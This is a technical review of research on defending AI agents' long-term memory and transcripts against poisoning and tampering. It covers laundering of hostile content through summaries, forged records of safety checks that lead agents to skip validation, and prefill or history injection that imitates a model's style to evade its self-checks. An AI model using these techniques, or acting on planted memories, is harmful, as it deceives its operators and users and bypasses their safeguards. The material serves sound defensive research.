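Saidi timed 20 signed weight changes on one machine. The median was 4.865 milliseconds, and the slowest took 6.488. These times include the database writes, and he did not time an unsigned version, so how long signing alone takes is unknown. Each change added about 966 bytes of records, or roughly a gigabyte per million changes, not counting indexes.

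To protect the tools, Jin and colleagues moved the tool server into an isolated virtual machine in a separate test without the guard or ledger. Tool calls took 12% to 22% longer, but this setup gives the operator evidence that the server runs the expected code.

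## Signed memory records for long-running agents

A transcript usually covers one run, but an agent's long-term memory holds material from many sessions, and the agent writes much of that material itself. This makes memory harder to protect, because the agent's summary of a hostile page gets a valid signature.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this *laundering*: a change that removes the untrusted origin of a piece of content but keeps its effect on the agent. It can happen in three ways:

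- **Self-summarisation:** the agent rewrites hostile text in its own words and saves it as its own note. A web page's request to send a customer list to an outside address whenever somebody mentions backups could survive this way.
- **Tool echo:** a trusted tool returns text that the attacker controls, and the memory lists the tool as the source.
- **Manufactured corroboration:** the attacker plants several untrusted items that agree, so a claim appears to have independent support.

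*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested six open-weight models on AgentDojo and found that their summaries made outside material look like the user's own history in 95.8% to 100% of cases. This happened even where the direct attack rarely succeeded. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and bigger models may keep better track of who said what.

### What a plain signature stops

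In the simplest signed memory, a server tags each entry on arrival and ignores any entry without a valid tag. Sharma (2026) tested this design in *SMSR* on an agent that answers questions about a fictional company's policies. The tag is a MAC over the entry's content, session and time. Hostile entries written directly to the database misled the agent in 93% to 100% of the 15 scenarios without tag checks, and in none with them. Hostile entries that a legitimate user submitted through the normal interface received valid tags and still misled the agent in at least 93% of scenarios.

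SMSR has a second component for those entries. It retrieves 20 memories, draws five at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times, and a judge model labels each answer so that the majority can win. If one of the 20 memories is hostile, each draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. In the worst case, every draw that includes it produces a bad answer, so the chance of a bad majority is:

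10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

Sharma measured 8.0% in 450 trials. The guarantee weakens to 40.2% for two hostile entries and 68.4% for three. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one, and it is unclear how the judge would recognise a malicious answer in real use, where nobody has listed the right answers in advance.

### How MemLineage records an entry's ancestry

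Ouyang and Hou designed MemLineage, published in May 2026, to track where a summary came from. They assume an attacker who knows the whole design and controls at least one source the agent reads, such as a web page or another agent's messages. The attacker can get text into memory only through the agent's normal routes. They trust the model's weights and the host process, which holds the signing keys.

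Each principal (here the user, the agent, or any tool or other agent with write permission) has its own key pair, and a local registry lists the public keys. An entry then goes through these steps:

1. When the agent saves an entry, the software records the writer, digests of the source data and the current context, and the entry's *parents*. These are the earlier entries that were in the model's context at the time.
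2. It gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new entry, and uses the parents' trust labels to set the new entry's label.
3. It signs the whole record, including the label, with the writer's key and adds a digest to a *Merkle log*. This is a tree of digests that lets an auditor confirm that an entry is in the log without reading the rest. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original digest in place.
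4. When the agent retrieves the entry later, the software checks the signature and the log. It drops the entry if either check fails and otherwise shows the trust label next to the text.
5. Before a sensitive tool call, such as a payment or an email, a *gate* finds the memories that the call's parameters came from. If an important parameter depends on an untrusted memory, the gate blocks the call.

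The operator can also set the gate to prompt the user, to remove the untrusted memory and let the agent try again, or to repair the call. For example, if the recipient of a payment came from a hostile note and a trusted bill lists a different one, the gate substitutes the recipient on the bill.

The labels are numbers, and a higher number means less trust: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted entries and 3 for external. A new entry takes the highest label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

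trust(new entry) = max { trust(p) : weight(p) > τ }

With the threshold τ at 0.3, an external page with a weight of 0.5 makes the summary external, no matter how many trusted parents the summary has. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries as long as every link in the chain has a weight above τ, so the guarantee depends on the weights being accurate.

The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. This misses no listed parent, but it also marks entries as untrusted when the page had no real influence on them. A second language model can instead score each parent's influence, which reduces unnecessary warnings but makes the chain less reliable. In one simulation, the score started at 0.9 and fell by 30% at each summary, reaching 0.22 at the fifth. This was below the threshold τ of 0.3, so the external label disappeared and the attack succeeded.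 The scores came from a script, so the simulation illustrates the weakness but doesn't measure how often a real scoring model would cause it.

MemLineage labels an entry as trusted if no parent has a weight above τ. An attacker can therefore get past the gate by hiding the entry's link to a hostile page or making the judge give that link a low score.

### MemLineage's results

The main test used scripted attacks and no live model, so each result shows whether the mechanism works on one fixed sequence of steps.

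| Attack | No defence | Signatures and log only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile entry from an unregistered writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hostile entry saved under the agent's key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Hostile material laundered through a summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

Ouyang and Hou also ran a two-session version with live models. In the first session the agent summarised an outside document, and in the second it retrieved only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the hostile action in 25% of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 20% of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did, but the samples are small enough that the true rates with the defence could be as high as 16% and 28%. A third model never attempted the action, so it provides no evidence about the defence.

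On six banking cases from AgentDojo, the ordinary agent fell for only one attack. The researchers then tested an agent deliberately set up to treat records in tool output as instructions. All six attacks succeeded against it with no defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six tasks when MemLineage's gate only blocked calls, and four when the gate could also repair payments from a trusted bill. The benchmark identified the trusted bills, which a real bank's software would have to do itself.

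MemLineage takes about 0.21 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.72 milliseconds to check and label eight retrieved entries, far less time than a model call. These times exclude the second model's scoring, which adds a model call for every write.

Ouyang and Hou report three ways to get past their default settings: saving a note with no recorded parent, keeping the hostile parent's weight below the threshold τ, and stretching the chain over many summaries. A strict mode blocked all three in the scripted tests. It treats any positive weight as a real link, lowers τ for summaries of summaries, and refuses sensitive actions that rest on a memory without parents. The last rule also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user saved a direct reminder to send an email. The user would have to confirm it again.

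### Authority that depends on origin

Louck argues that lineage tracking has a basic flaw, because an attacker can influence the link between a page and the note derived from it. Louck calls a defence *malleable* if laundering an item can raise the authority the defence gives it without approval from a trusted source. By that definition, filters that judge an entry's wording are malleable too.

Louck's own design, TMA-NM, bases an entry's authority on where it came from:

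- Software outside the model, the *monitor*, labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action. The agent's own notes can only inform it, and untrusted material has no authority.
- A note based on untrusted material stays untrusted, and so does a tool's output if any of the tool's inputs were untrusted.
- An untrusted value, such as a payee's account number, can lead to an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. The approval works once and covers the tool, the value and the amount.
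- A hash-chained log records each decision.

The two sources must have separate identities and administrators, and must not share a data supplier. A company's own register and a bank's confirmation would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for software to explore every state they can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. The checker produced three results:

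- If the gate decides from content or from an alterable link, an attacker can reach a forbidden action by writing an untrusted entry, having the agent paraphrase it, and waiting for the agent to act on it.
- If the software does not record an entry's origin when it writes the entry, a forbidden action is also reachable.
- Under TMA-NM's rule, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a forbidden action.

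Louck also used the checker to show that no single step can break the rule, then argued by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. The proofs are sound for the model, but much of the conclusion follows directly from the model's assumptions. In the model, paraphrasing can erase a link but never change an origin label, so it cannot affect a gate that reads only origin labels.

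### The benchmark

MEM-INV-Bench, Louck's set of tests, covers 12 areas of work, such as payroll, travel and healthcare. The attacker tries to make the agent pay, buy something, change a setting or send data. The benchmark was run on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The laundering column below averages the three forms of laundering, each with 192 trials per defence.

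| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundered attack succeeds | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Information-flow control* tracks how trusted and untrusted data combine while an agent works. The version in the benchmark covers a single session and assumes stored memory is clean, so it could not have stopped any of these attacks. The lineage rule resisted manufactured corroboration but failed against summaries and tool echoes.

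TMA-NM also blocked every attack in a 96-episode test with Mem0, a widely available memory system that rewrites entries as it stores them. The undefended agent failed in half of the episodes. TMA-NM takes about 1.3 microseconds to make a decision. When Louck removed the option of confirmation by trusted sources, attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed in a related test fell from 96% to 77%.

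*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* supports the same principle with a different system. Its gate also relies on the origin that the platform recorded for a memory, not on the memory's wording, and it allowed no unauthorised action with any of the models. Filters that read the text either missed laundered memories or also blocked harmless actions.

### Whether the comparison is fair to MemLineage

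The benchmark's lineage row comes from a short rule Louck wrote in MemLineage's style, not from MemLineage's own code. The rule allows an action unless a supporting memory still has a link to an untrusted source. When the link is missing or unclear, the rule treats the memory as trusted. MemLineage does have this fallback, so the criticism is partly right.

In the summarisation test, however, the agent's paraphrase removes the link. MemLineage's standard integration automatically lists the entries an agent has just retrieved as parents of what it writes next. In the main results, each of those parents also had a weight of 1, so paraphrasing a retrieved page would not remove the link. The link could disappear if the scaffold saved a note without a recorded retrieval, or if a judge model scored the page too low. The test result therefore applies to some configurations of MemLineage but not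 to the one used for its main results.

Tool-echo attacks are harder to prevent. Louck tried a stricter lineage rule that refuses any action whose origin is unclear. The rule cut the success rate of summarisation attacks from 78% to 0%, but tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time because their link to a trusted tool was genuine. It also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker may influence what an audited tool returns, but none of their four trust labels is specific to such results.

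Some of Louck's other figures are weak evidence about MemLineage. In a study of attack styles, the lineage rule allowed 24.4% of blatant attacks because it let a memory lead to an action even when the memory's source was known to be hostile. MemLineage's gate is designed to block such actions. In another test, the lineage rule did not stop an attack that sent data to an outsider, because the address did not conflict with any entry in a register. MemLineage does not depend on such conflicts. Louck also writes that MemLineage gives legitimate outside information no way to lead to an action, although its gate can prompt the user to approve one.

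The benchmark also favors TMA-NM because every memory in it already has the right origin label. In practice, the monitor needs a record of what the agent had read before writing a note to label it correctly, which is the same information lineage tracking is meant to capture. Louck lists correct labels as an assumption and acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which memory a value came from, especially if the model assembles it from several fragments.

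The benchmark results give good reason to use cautious defaults and to require independent confirmation before an action. An operator could add both to MemLineage. The results are weak evidence for ranking the two systems. A reliable ranking would require running MemLineage's released code, with full weights and strict mode, on the same attacks.

### Forged records of past checks

Agents also store notes about their earlier work so that they do not have to repeat it. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on these notes called FARMA. The attacker needs permission to write to memory, for instance through a compromised plugin. The attacker adds false records of a completed safety check, then more records that cite them. The records contain no command, and the agent skips the check because its own history lists it as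 done.

The attack worked in all 50 trials with each of three models on an agent that is supposed to validate patient data before importing it. It worked in about half the trials on a question-answering agent and a shopping agent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to the other evidence those two agents had when they decided, such as search results or product listings.

FARMA defeated A-MemGuard, a defence designed to catch hostile memories that look harmless on their own. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the lines of reasoning that related memories would lead to, flags those that diverge from the consensus, and saves them as lessons about what to avoid. The conference version explains that without this check, a hostile memory can reinforce itself, because the agent stores the bad outcome as a precedent.

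Consensus is unreliable when the attacker can write most of the entries. FARMA's false records agree with one another, so they become the consensus. Karamchandani and colleagues tested A-MemGuard with simple rules and with a language model as judge, and the attack on the patient-data agent still succeeded in every trial. With the simple rules, the attack's success rate fell only from 52% to 46% on the question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on the shopping agent. A-MemGuard also needs more than one memory to make a comparison, and an adaptation in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check when there is only one.

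A-MemGuard did much better in Sharma's tests, where a single hostile entry among 20 legitimate ones succeeded only 3.8% of the time. But Sharma's version used a different check, which compared the model's answers with and without memory. The questions were about a fictional company, so the model could not have known the right answers without memory. The check would therefore presumably flag correct memories too, but Sharma does not report how often it did.

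Karamchandani and colleagues also built a filter, SENTINEL, that scores an entry's wording and structure. It stopped every attack on the patient-data agent and flagged none of 326 genuine records. But in their preliminary test, it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew its patterns and reworded the records.

### Checking memory against what ran

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) describes PoEM, a system that keeps a separate ledger of the safety checks an agent has actually carried out, instead of judging the wording. Only the code that runs the agent's actions can write to this ledger, and that code protects the entries with a keyed hash chain.

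When the agent proposes to skip a check, PoEM looks in the ledger for a record of that check on the same subject, such as a particular batch of patient data. If the ledger is intact and contains a match, the agent may skip the check. Otherwise PoEM runs it. An attacker can write any claim in the agent's memory, but doing so does not create an entry in the ledger.

Rahman and Kim compared PoEM with several alternatives on agents similar to those in the FARMA study. The table gives results for reworded attacks. "Skips kept" is the share of cases in which the agent could still skip a check that had really taken place.

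| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Skips kept, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed entries | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always run the check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

SENTINEL rejected a third of the genuine records here because some of them used the same audit-log style as the forgeries. GPT-4o mini gave almost the same results as GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim conclude that more capable models are easier to fool with this attack because they recognize a subtle hint that a check is unnecessary. This is closer to a hypothesis than a finding, since it rests on three models, two of them closely related.

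Signing failed because the test assumed the attacker had taken over a component with write permission, so the false records had valid signatures. This baseline accepted records from any authorised writer. A system with a separate key for each writer, such as MemLineage, could at least show that a plugin had written a record about the agent's own work, and a stricter policy could then ignore that record.

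The simplest alternative to PoEM is to run the check every time, which is just as secure. PoEM saves repeated work, which matters if a check is slow or needs a person's approval but matters little if the check is quick. Consulting the ledger took 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 entries and 150 milliseconds with 100,000. The time grew because PoEM verified the whole chain each time. A model call took about 1.2 seconds. The ledger was held in the computer's working memory, and storing it safely on disk would make consulting it slower.

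Restoring an old copy is a serious problem for a transcript but does less harm with the ledger, where a missing entry only makes the agent repeat a check. Old entries are a bigger worry, because they never expire and the data may have changed since the check. Entries also have no field for the result. Unless the software records only successful checks, the agent could skip a check because an earlier one ran, even if that one failed.

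PoEM protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it. If a false memory leads the agent to some other harmful action, the ledger offers no protection.

### Authorised false entries and a compromised host

PoEM can test a claim about the agent's own actions because its runtime records them. It has no such record for a claim about the outside world, such as a supplier's new account number or a change in company policy. Sharma had an attacker talk to an agent as an ordinary user until the agent saved a false policy under a valid tag. The false entry was among the retrieved memories in all 150 trials, and it misled the undefended agent in 65.3% of them. SMSR's repeated sampling reduced this to 5.3%.

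TMA-NM requires a second source only for untrusted values. It accepts a value that comes directly from a trusted tool without confirmation, so one compromised tool could still cause a harmful payment. For untrusted values, requiring two sources stopped the attacks when Louck compromised one source, but 67% of attacks succeeded when both were compromised. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks too, but legitimate actions with fewer sources then need the user's approval. TMA-NM also controls only actions, so a false memory can still distort the agent's answers to the user.

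All four designs depend on software that the attacker must not control. An attacker who takes over MemLineage's host process can sign new entries as any principal whose key it holds, label them as trusted and switch off the gate. The same is true of TMA-NM's monitor and of the runtime that writes PoEM's ledger. Sharma recommends keeping SMSR's key in separate hardware or a secrets manager and changing it regularly. But changing the key invalidates every earlier memory, so the agent loses its history unless the operator can review and re-sign the old entries.

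MemLineage's log offers limited help after a break-in because its latest digest is stored on the same host as the keys. Even if a copy of that digest were kept on another machine, the intruder could still add false entries with valid signatures. Ouyang and Hou suggest protecting the keys with a trusted execution environment, but they did not test this.

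## Asking a model whether its earlier turns are its own

The signed memories and ledgers depend on keys or records that somebody has to keep safe. An operator who has neither could ask the model whether it wrote the assistant turns in its transcript. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it can't answer from memory. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of models' self-knowledge, describes this kind of self-recognition as attribution based on regularities in the text rather than recall.

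In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell whether earlier turns are their own. They call this ability *prefill awareness*, using "prefill" to mean any assistant text that somebody inserted or edited, including whole earlier turns.

### A test with harmless preferences

Wang and colleagues tested models on everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model may object to harmful text no matter who wrote it. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, and 1,527 remained after deduplication. The researchers asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions for which that model chose the same option all seven times. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option or, for comparison, for the option the model preferred.

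The inserted text went in one of three places:

- **Reasoning:** the beginning of a chain of reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence. Closed models such as Claude do not let outsiders write their real reasoning, so there the researchers put it in the visible reply, after a tag that marks thinking.
- **Start of the answer:** about 25 words of a reply, which the model then continued.
- **Past turn:** a complete earlier answer, followed by a user message that asked for a final choice. This is a small case of history injection.

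The test works only on models that continue a prefill and have stable preferences. Of 75 combinations of model and provider, 23 continued all the trial prefills properly. Eight models also had at least 327 stable preferences, enough to distinguish a 60% rate from 50%. They were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. Each model had its own set of questions, so comparisons between models are rough.

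Wang and colleagues scored two outcomes. *Detection* means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of the earlier text was not its own. In the standard version, the question mentions a possible prefill attack and the model must answer without reasoning first. *Resistance* means that the continuation moves from the inserted position back towards the model's usual choice, whether or not the model identifies the text as foreign.

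### What Claude Opus 4.5 caught

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its preference. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Place of the insertion | Insertions caught | Untouched transcripts flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Past turn | 9% | 0% | 54.5% |

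The paper's main figure for inserted reasoning is a balanced accuracy of 67.6%, which corresponds to a catch rate of 35.2%:

(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

The model scored 67.6% overall, but it missed about 65% of the tampered transcripts and made no mistakes on the untouched ones. The appendices give 67.2% and 72% for the same setting, so the decimals don't mean much.

An operator therefore learns much more when Opus 4.5 disowns a turn than when it claims one. If the model disowns a turn in this setting, the operator should investigate. Having few false positives matters especially when tampering is rare, because false alarms could otherwise outnumber real detections. If the model claims the turn, the odds of tampering fall by only about a third for reasoning and by 9% for a past turn. The observed false-positive rate of zero is also uncertain. If the untouched runs covered all 652 of the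 model's stable questions, a true rate of up to about 0.5% would still fit the result.

Sonnet 4.5 did better than the larger Claude model. It caught 89% of insertions in the reasoning and 66% at the start of the answer, but it flagged 2.6% of untouched answers and 4.0% of untouched past turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open-weight models caught almost nothing.

The check requires one more model call to reread the transcript. But the detector is the same model that has just read the tampered text, so text that steers the agent may also influence the detector's verdict.

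### Stronger questioning

When allowed to think before answering, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the reasoning insertions, with a reported balanced accuracy of 96%. If the two figures come from the same runs, the model also wrongly flagged about 3% of untouched transcripts.

We can learn little from the 95% figure about protecting real reasoning. The researchers had another model sort the explanations that Opus 4.5 gave when it detected an insertion. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations cited an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking tag, which Opus 4.5 rarely writes in answer to a casual question. An attacker who edited Claude's actual reasoning would leave no such tag, but the sealed thinking block already protects against that kind of edit.

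The past-turn result matters more for protection because most assistant text in a transcript has no seal. Balanced accuracy for past turns rose from near chance to between 69% and 72% when the model could reason or when the question explained how the attack works and which signs to look for. About two-thirds of the explanations cited an unfamiliar style, and half cited a contradiction between the earlier answer and the later one. That contradiction appears only if the model has already gone back to its own preference instead of following the false turn.

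Leaving out any mention of an attack lowered accuracy in every condition, so an operator using this check should mention that one is possible. The operator could also put a warning in the system prompt, which raised Opus 4.5's detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. With the warning, however, the model wrongly backed away from its earlier answer in 12% of untouched conversations in the past-turn test, up from 1%. An agent that second-guessed its genuine decisions that often would be tiresome to run.

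### Foreign style and imitation

Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions in the table. When a different model rephrased them without changing the argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Rephrasing made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The Claude models evidently rely a good deal on style to detect insertions.

Imitation instead made insertions harder to detect. When the inserted text followed examples of the model's genuine answers, Opus 4.5 caught 6% of reasoning insertions and none of the other insertions. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for reasoning insertions fell from 89% to 4%. Asking the model may therefore expose an intruder who pastes in text from elsewhere, but it offers little protection against one who has seen how the model usually writes. Anyone who can edit a transcript can normally read it too, and so has examples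 to imitate.

Some models fail even on crude forgeries. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of the 2,076 insertions that Wang and colleagues had rewritten in pirate dialect. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in capital letters with rows of exclamation marks but 96% of those in cute internet slang. The researchers note that text this strange may lead a model to role-play, so these figures aren't comparable with the main results.

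### Changing course without raising an alarm

Detection and resistance had almost no correlation across the eight models (r = 0.08). Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

| Place of the insertion | Flagged the text but followed it | Changed course without flagging the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 4% | 28% |

An operator who watches only for alarms would miss the cases in the last column, although the agent reached the same result there as it would have without the inserted text. In the middle column, the model had already followed the inserted text before anyone asked whether its earlier turns were its own, so an alarm is useful only if the software asks before carrying out the agent's next action.

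Resistance depends mostly on whether the inserted text conflicts with what the model would normally choose. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed, and a model resisted less on questions where its preference was weaker. This suggests that resistance gives little protection against changes to facts. If somebody changes 15 degrees to 35, the weather agent has no usual temperature to return to. The detection question doesn't cover that edit either, because it is only about the assistant's own text and the temperature is in a tool result.

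The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions on ethics and on subjects such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. The model blamed a leading question or apologised for overthinking, and essentially none of its replies described the inserted text as something it had not written. This is awkward for a security team because the model may refuse to follow an intruder's text and still record the episode as its own mistake.

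Outside researchers can run only the past-turn version of the test on newer Claude models, because those models reject prefills. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though it improved on most other alignment measures. That result has more to do with whether a model resists a prefill than whether it detects one.

### Transcripts from agents at work

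The preference questions are short and tidy. Wang and colleagues also tried longer transcripts, where the model's answers proved much harder to interpret.

The researchers first gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent misbehaves, for example by accessing data without authorisation. The model wrote the next message, then answered whether the earlier ones were its own. Opus 4.5 answered that they were not in 88% of the transcripts. This is far above 9% to 35%, but the experiment has no control, because the researchers could not easily get Opus 4.5 to produce such transcripts itself. A model that denied all misconduct, including its own, would score just as well. An agent's denial after an incident is therefore weak evidence that somebody edited the log.

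The next experiment did have controls. Six models produced harmless transcripts of three kinds: fixes for real software bugs from the SWE-bench test set, other agent tasks, and ordinary chats. Each model then judged its own transcripts and those of other models, under four wordings of the question. The table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across these wordings for four of the models.

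| Model | Coding | Other agent tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52–80% | 50–73% | 51–55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53–86% | 46–75% | 49–59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67–81% | 49–67% | 42–55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41–58% | 50–78% | 54–74% |

GPT-5.2 was the best on chats and close to guessing on code, while the Claude models showed roughly the reverse. No wording of the question worked best in every case. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first reduced its accuracy on coding from 80% to 52%, but it raised Opus 4.6's from 54% to 78%. An operator would have to calibrate the question on genuine and altered transcripts from their own agent, and recalibrate it after each change of model. The Claude results exclude transcripts by other Claude models, so they don't show whether Opus 4.5 would notice a turn that Sonnet 4.5 had written.

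The results are uneven partly because models' answers depend on more than authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias lets competent inserted work pass the check and makes an untampered run that went badly look like tampering.

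Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, answering "not me" to almost every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Its catch rate on foreign transcripts was therefore very high, but that number alone is misleading because the model would also have flagged most honest runs. The more detailed question, which explained the attack, raised its balanced accuracy to 86%, so the failure was at least partly due to the wording.

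The researchers also found that Inspect, the program they used to run the tests, had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them from a log. Inspect's viewer did not show the tags, but the model received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that a message was foreign. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's results on chats by 24 percentage points, and on coding runs by about 8 points in the opposite direction. Ordinary scaffolds also alter stored messages, and a model could mistake the traces for tampering. An intruder who writes through the same software would leave the same traces as everyone else, so the traces would not reveal the intrusion.

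To compare models on identical material, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. They asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the rest. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a replaced turn as more suspicious than an untouched one, so chance is 0.5. Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, Opus 4.5 0.75 and GPT-5.2 0.66, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, meaning it usually rated the untouched turn as more suspicious. The models had not written any of the original conversations, so the test measures whether they notice a break in style, which is arguably what an operator needs. But even the best detectors were poor at identifying the inserted sentences, whereas a hash chain can locate the first altered turn if its old digests are available.

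The models rarely mentioned tampering unless asked. When the researchers told them only to continue the altered conversations, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned it. In *Prefill awareness*, a summary from March 2026, four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues) had already called the ability to detect tampering inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

### Judging a single text

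Earlier studies disagree about whether models recognise their own writing. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), two found recognition above chance, while another tested ten models and found that they consistently failed. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to how each study asked the question.

St. Amand and colleagues asked models either to choose which of two texts they had written or to say whether they had written a single text. Models did better with two texts, but an operator checking a transcript has only one version. An operator who had a genuine copy could detect tampering by comparing the files. The version of the test closest to history injection shows one text in an assistant turn. In that version, all 12 models scored within five percentage points of chance after adjustment for differences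 in strength between them. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 54.4%, compared with 79.2% when it had two texts to choose from.

The adjustment matters because models tend to claim text that they think is good. They easily recognised their own work when it was compared with a weaker model's, but often did worse than chance when it was compared with a stronger model's. A model might therefore accept false turns written by a stronger model more readily than clumsy ones, which is the same weakness as the bias towards successful code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers did not test long agent transcripts.

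The wording of the question matters just as much for open-weight models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled ten models with openings to harmful answers, then asked either whether the model had meant its answer or whether anyone had tampered with it. When asked about intention, the models said they had meant 25.3% of the prefilled answers on average. Qwen3-14B did best. It said it had meant 12.7% of its prefilled answers and 86.8% of its natural ones, a balanced accuracy of 87%. When asked about tampering, the same model denied it almost every time, whether or not its answer had been prefilled, and scored no better than chance.

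The models' apparent recognition was largely a reaction to harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues edited the weights of six models to remove the direction associated with refusal, the difference between prefilled and natural answers nearly disappeared. A model that relies on this reaction has little basis for detecting false text that is harmless, such as a wrong temperature. Extra training made the answers about intention more accurate but did not improve the answers about tampering. On most models it also made prefill attacks succeed more often, so a developer who trained a model this way could make it less secure.

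### The signal inside the model

A model may process its own text differently even if it gives the wrong answer when asked. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through the *entropy* of a model's predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. H is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. The researchers had five open-weight models answer the same 20 questions, then fed every answer to every model as if it were that model's own turn. Each model had the lowest entropy on the answers it had written itself. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, did not show the effect.

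Part of the explanation is *surprise*, S = −log p, where p is now the probability the model had given to the token that actually came next. The researchers added single tokens to a context, some likely and some unlikely, and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

When a model generates its own text, the surprise S of its tokens equals on average the entropy H, which is the expected surprise, so the first term averages to zero. In the chat format β was clearly negative, so entropy falls as the reply goes on. Text from elsewhere tends to contain more surprising tokens, which raise the entropy again. The model's activations also encode surprise, and shifting them towards higher surprise raised the entropy.

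This signal could in principle let a model detect inserted text, but the model doesn't appear to use it when asked. In another experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to pick a food and explain its choice, but they started its reply with haggis. They then asked it whether the opening was a prefill. On five such topics, the probability that it said yes ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the model's stored processing of the question with its processing of a question that asked for haggis. The probability dropped below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict.

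The model therefore seems to compare what the question led it to plan with what the reply contains, and to do so only when asked whether the reply is its own. To test whether surprise played a part, the researchers split the swap into two components. The component along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect.

This means that an operator who relies on the model's stated answer ignores a second source of evidence. It also suggests that the stated answer will miss a false reply that stays on the topic the question called for, such as a weather report with a changed figure, because the plan and the content agree.

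Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to prefills could support a defence against jailbreaks, but they did not build one. J-Anchor also reads activations, but it measures harm and refusal rather than authorship. A defence based on surprise would have to handle well-known passages, which are also easy to predict, and false turns that an attacker had the same model write. The experiments used simple questions and older open-weight models. Nobody knows how the signal behaves in agents' transcripts, which mix the model's own text with long tool results and documents.

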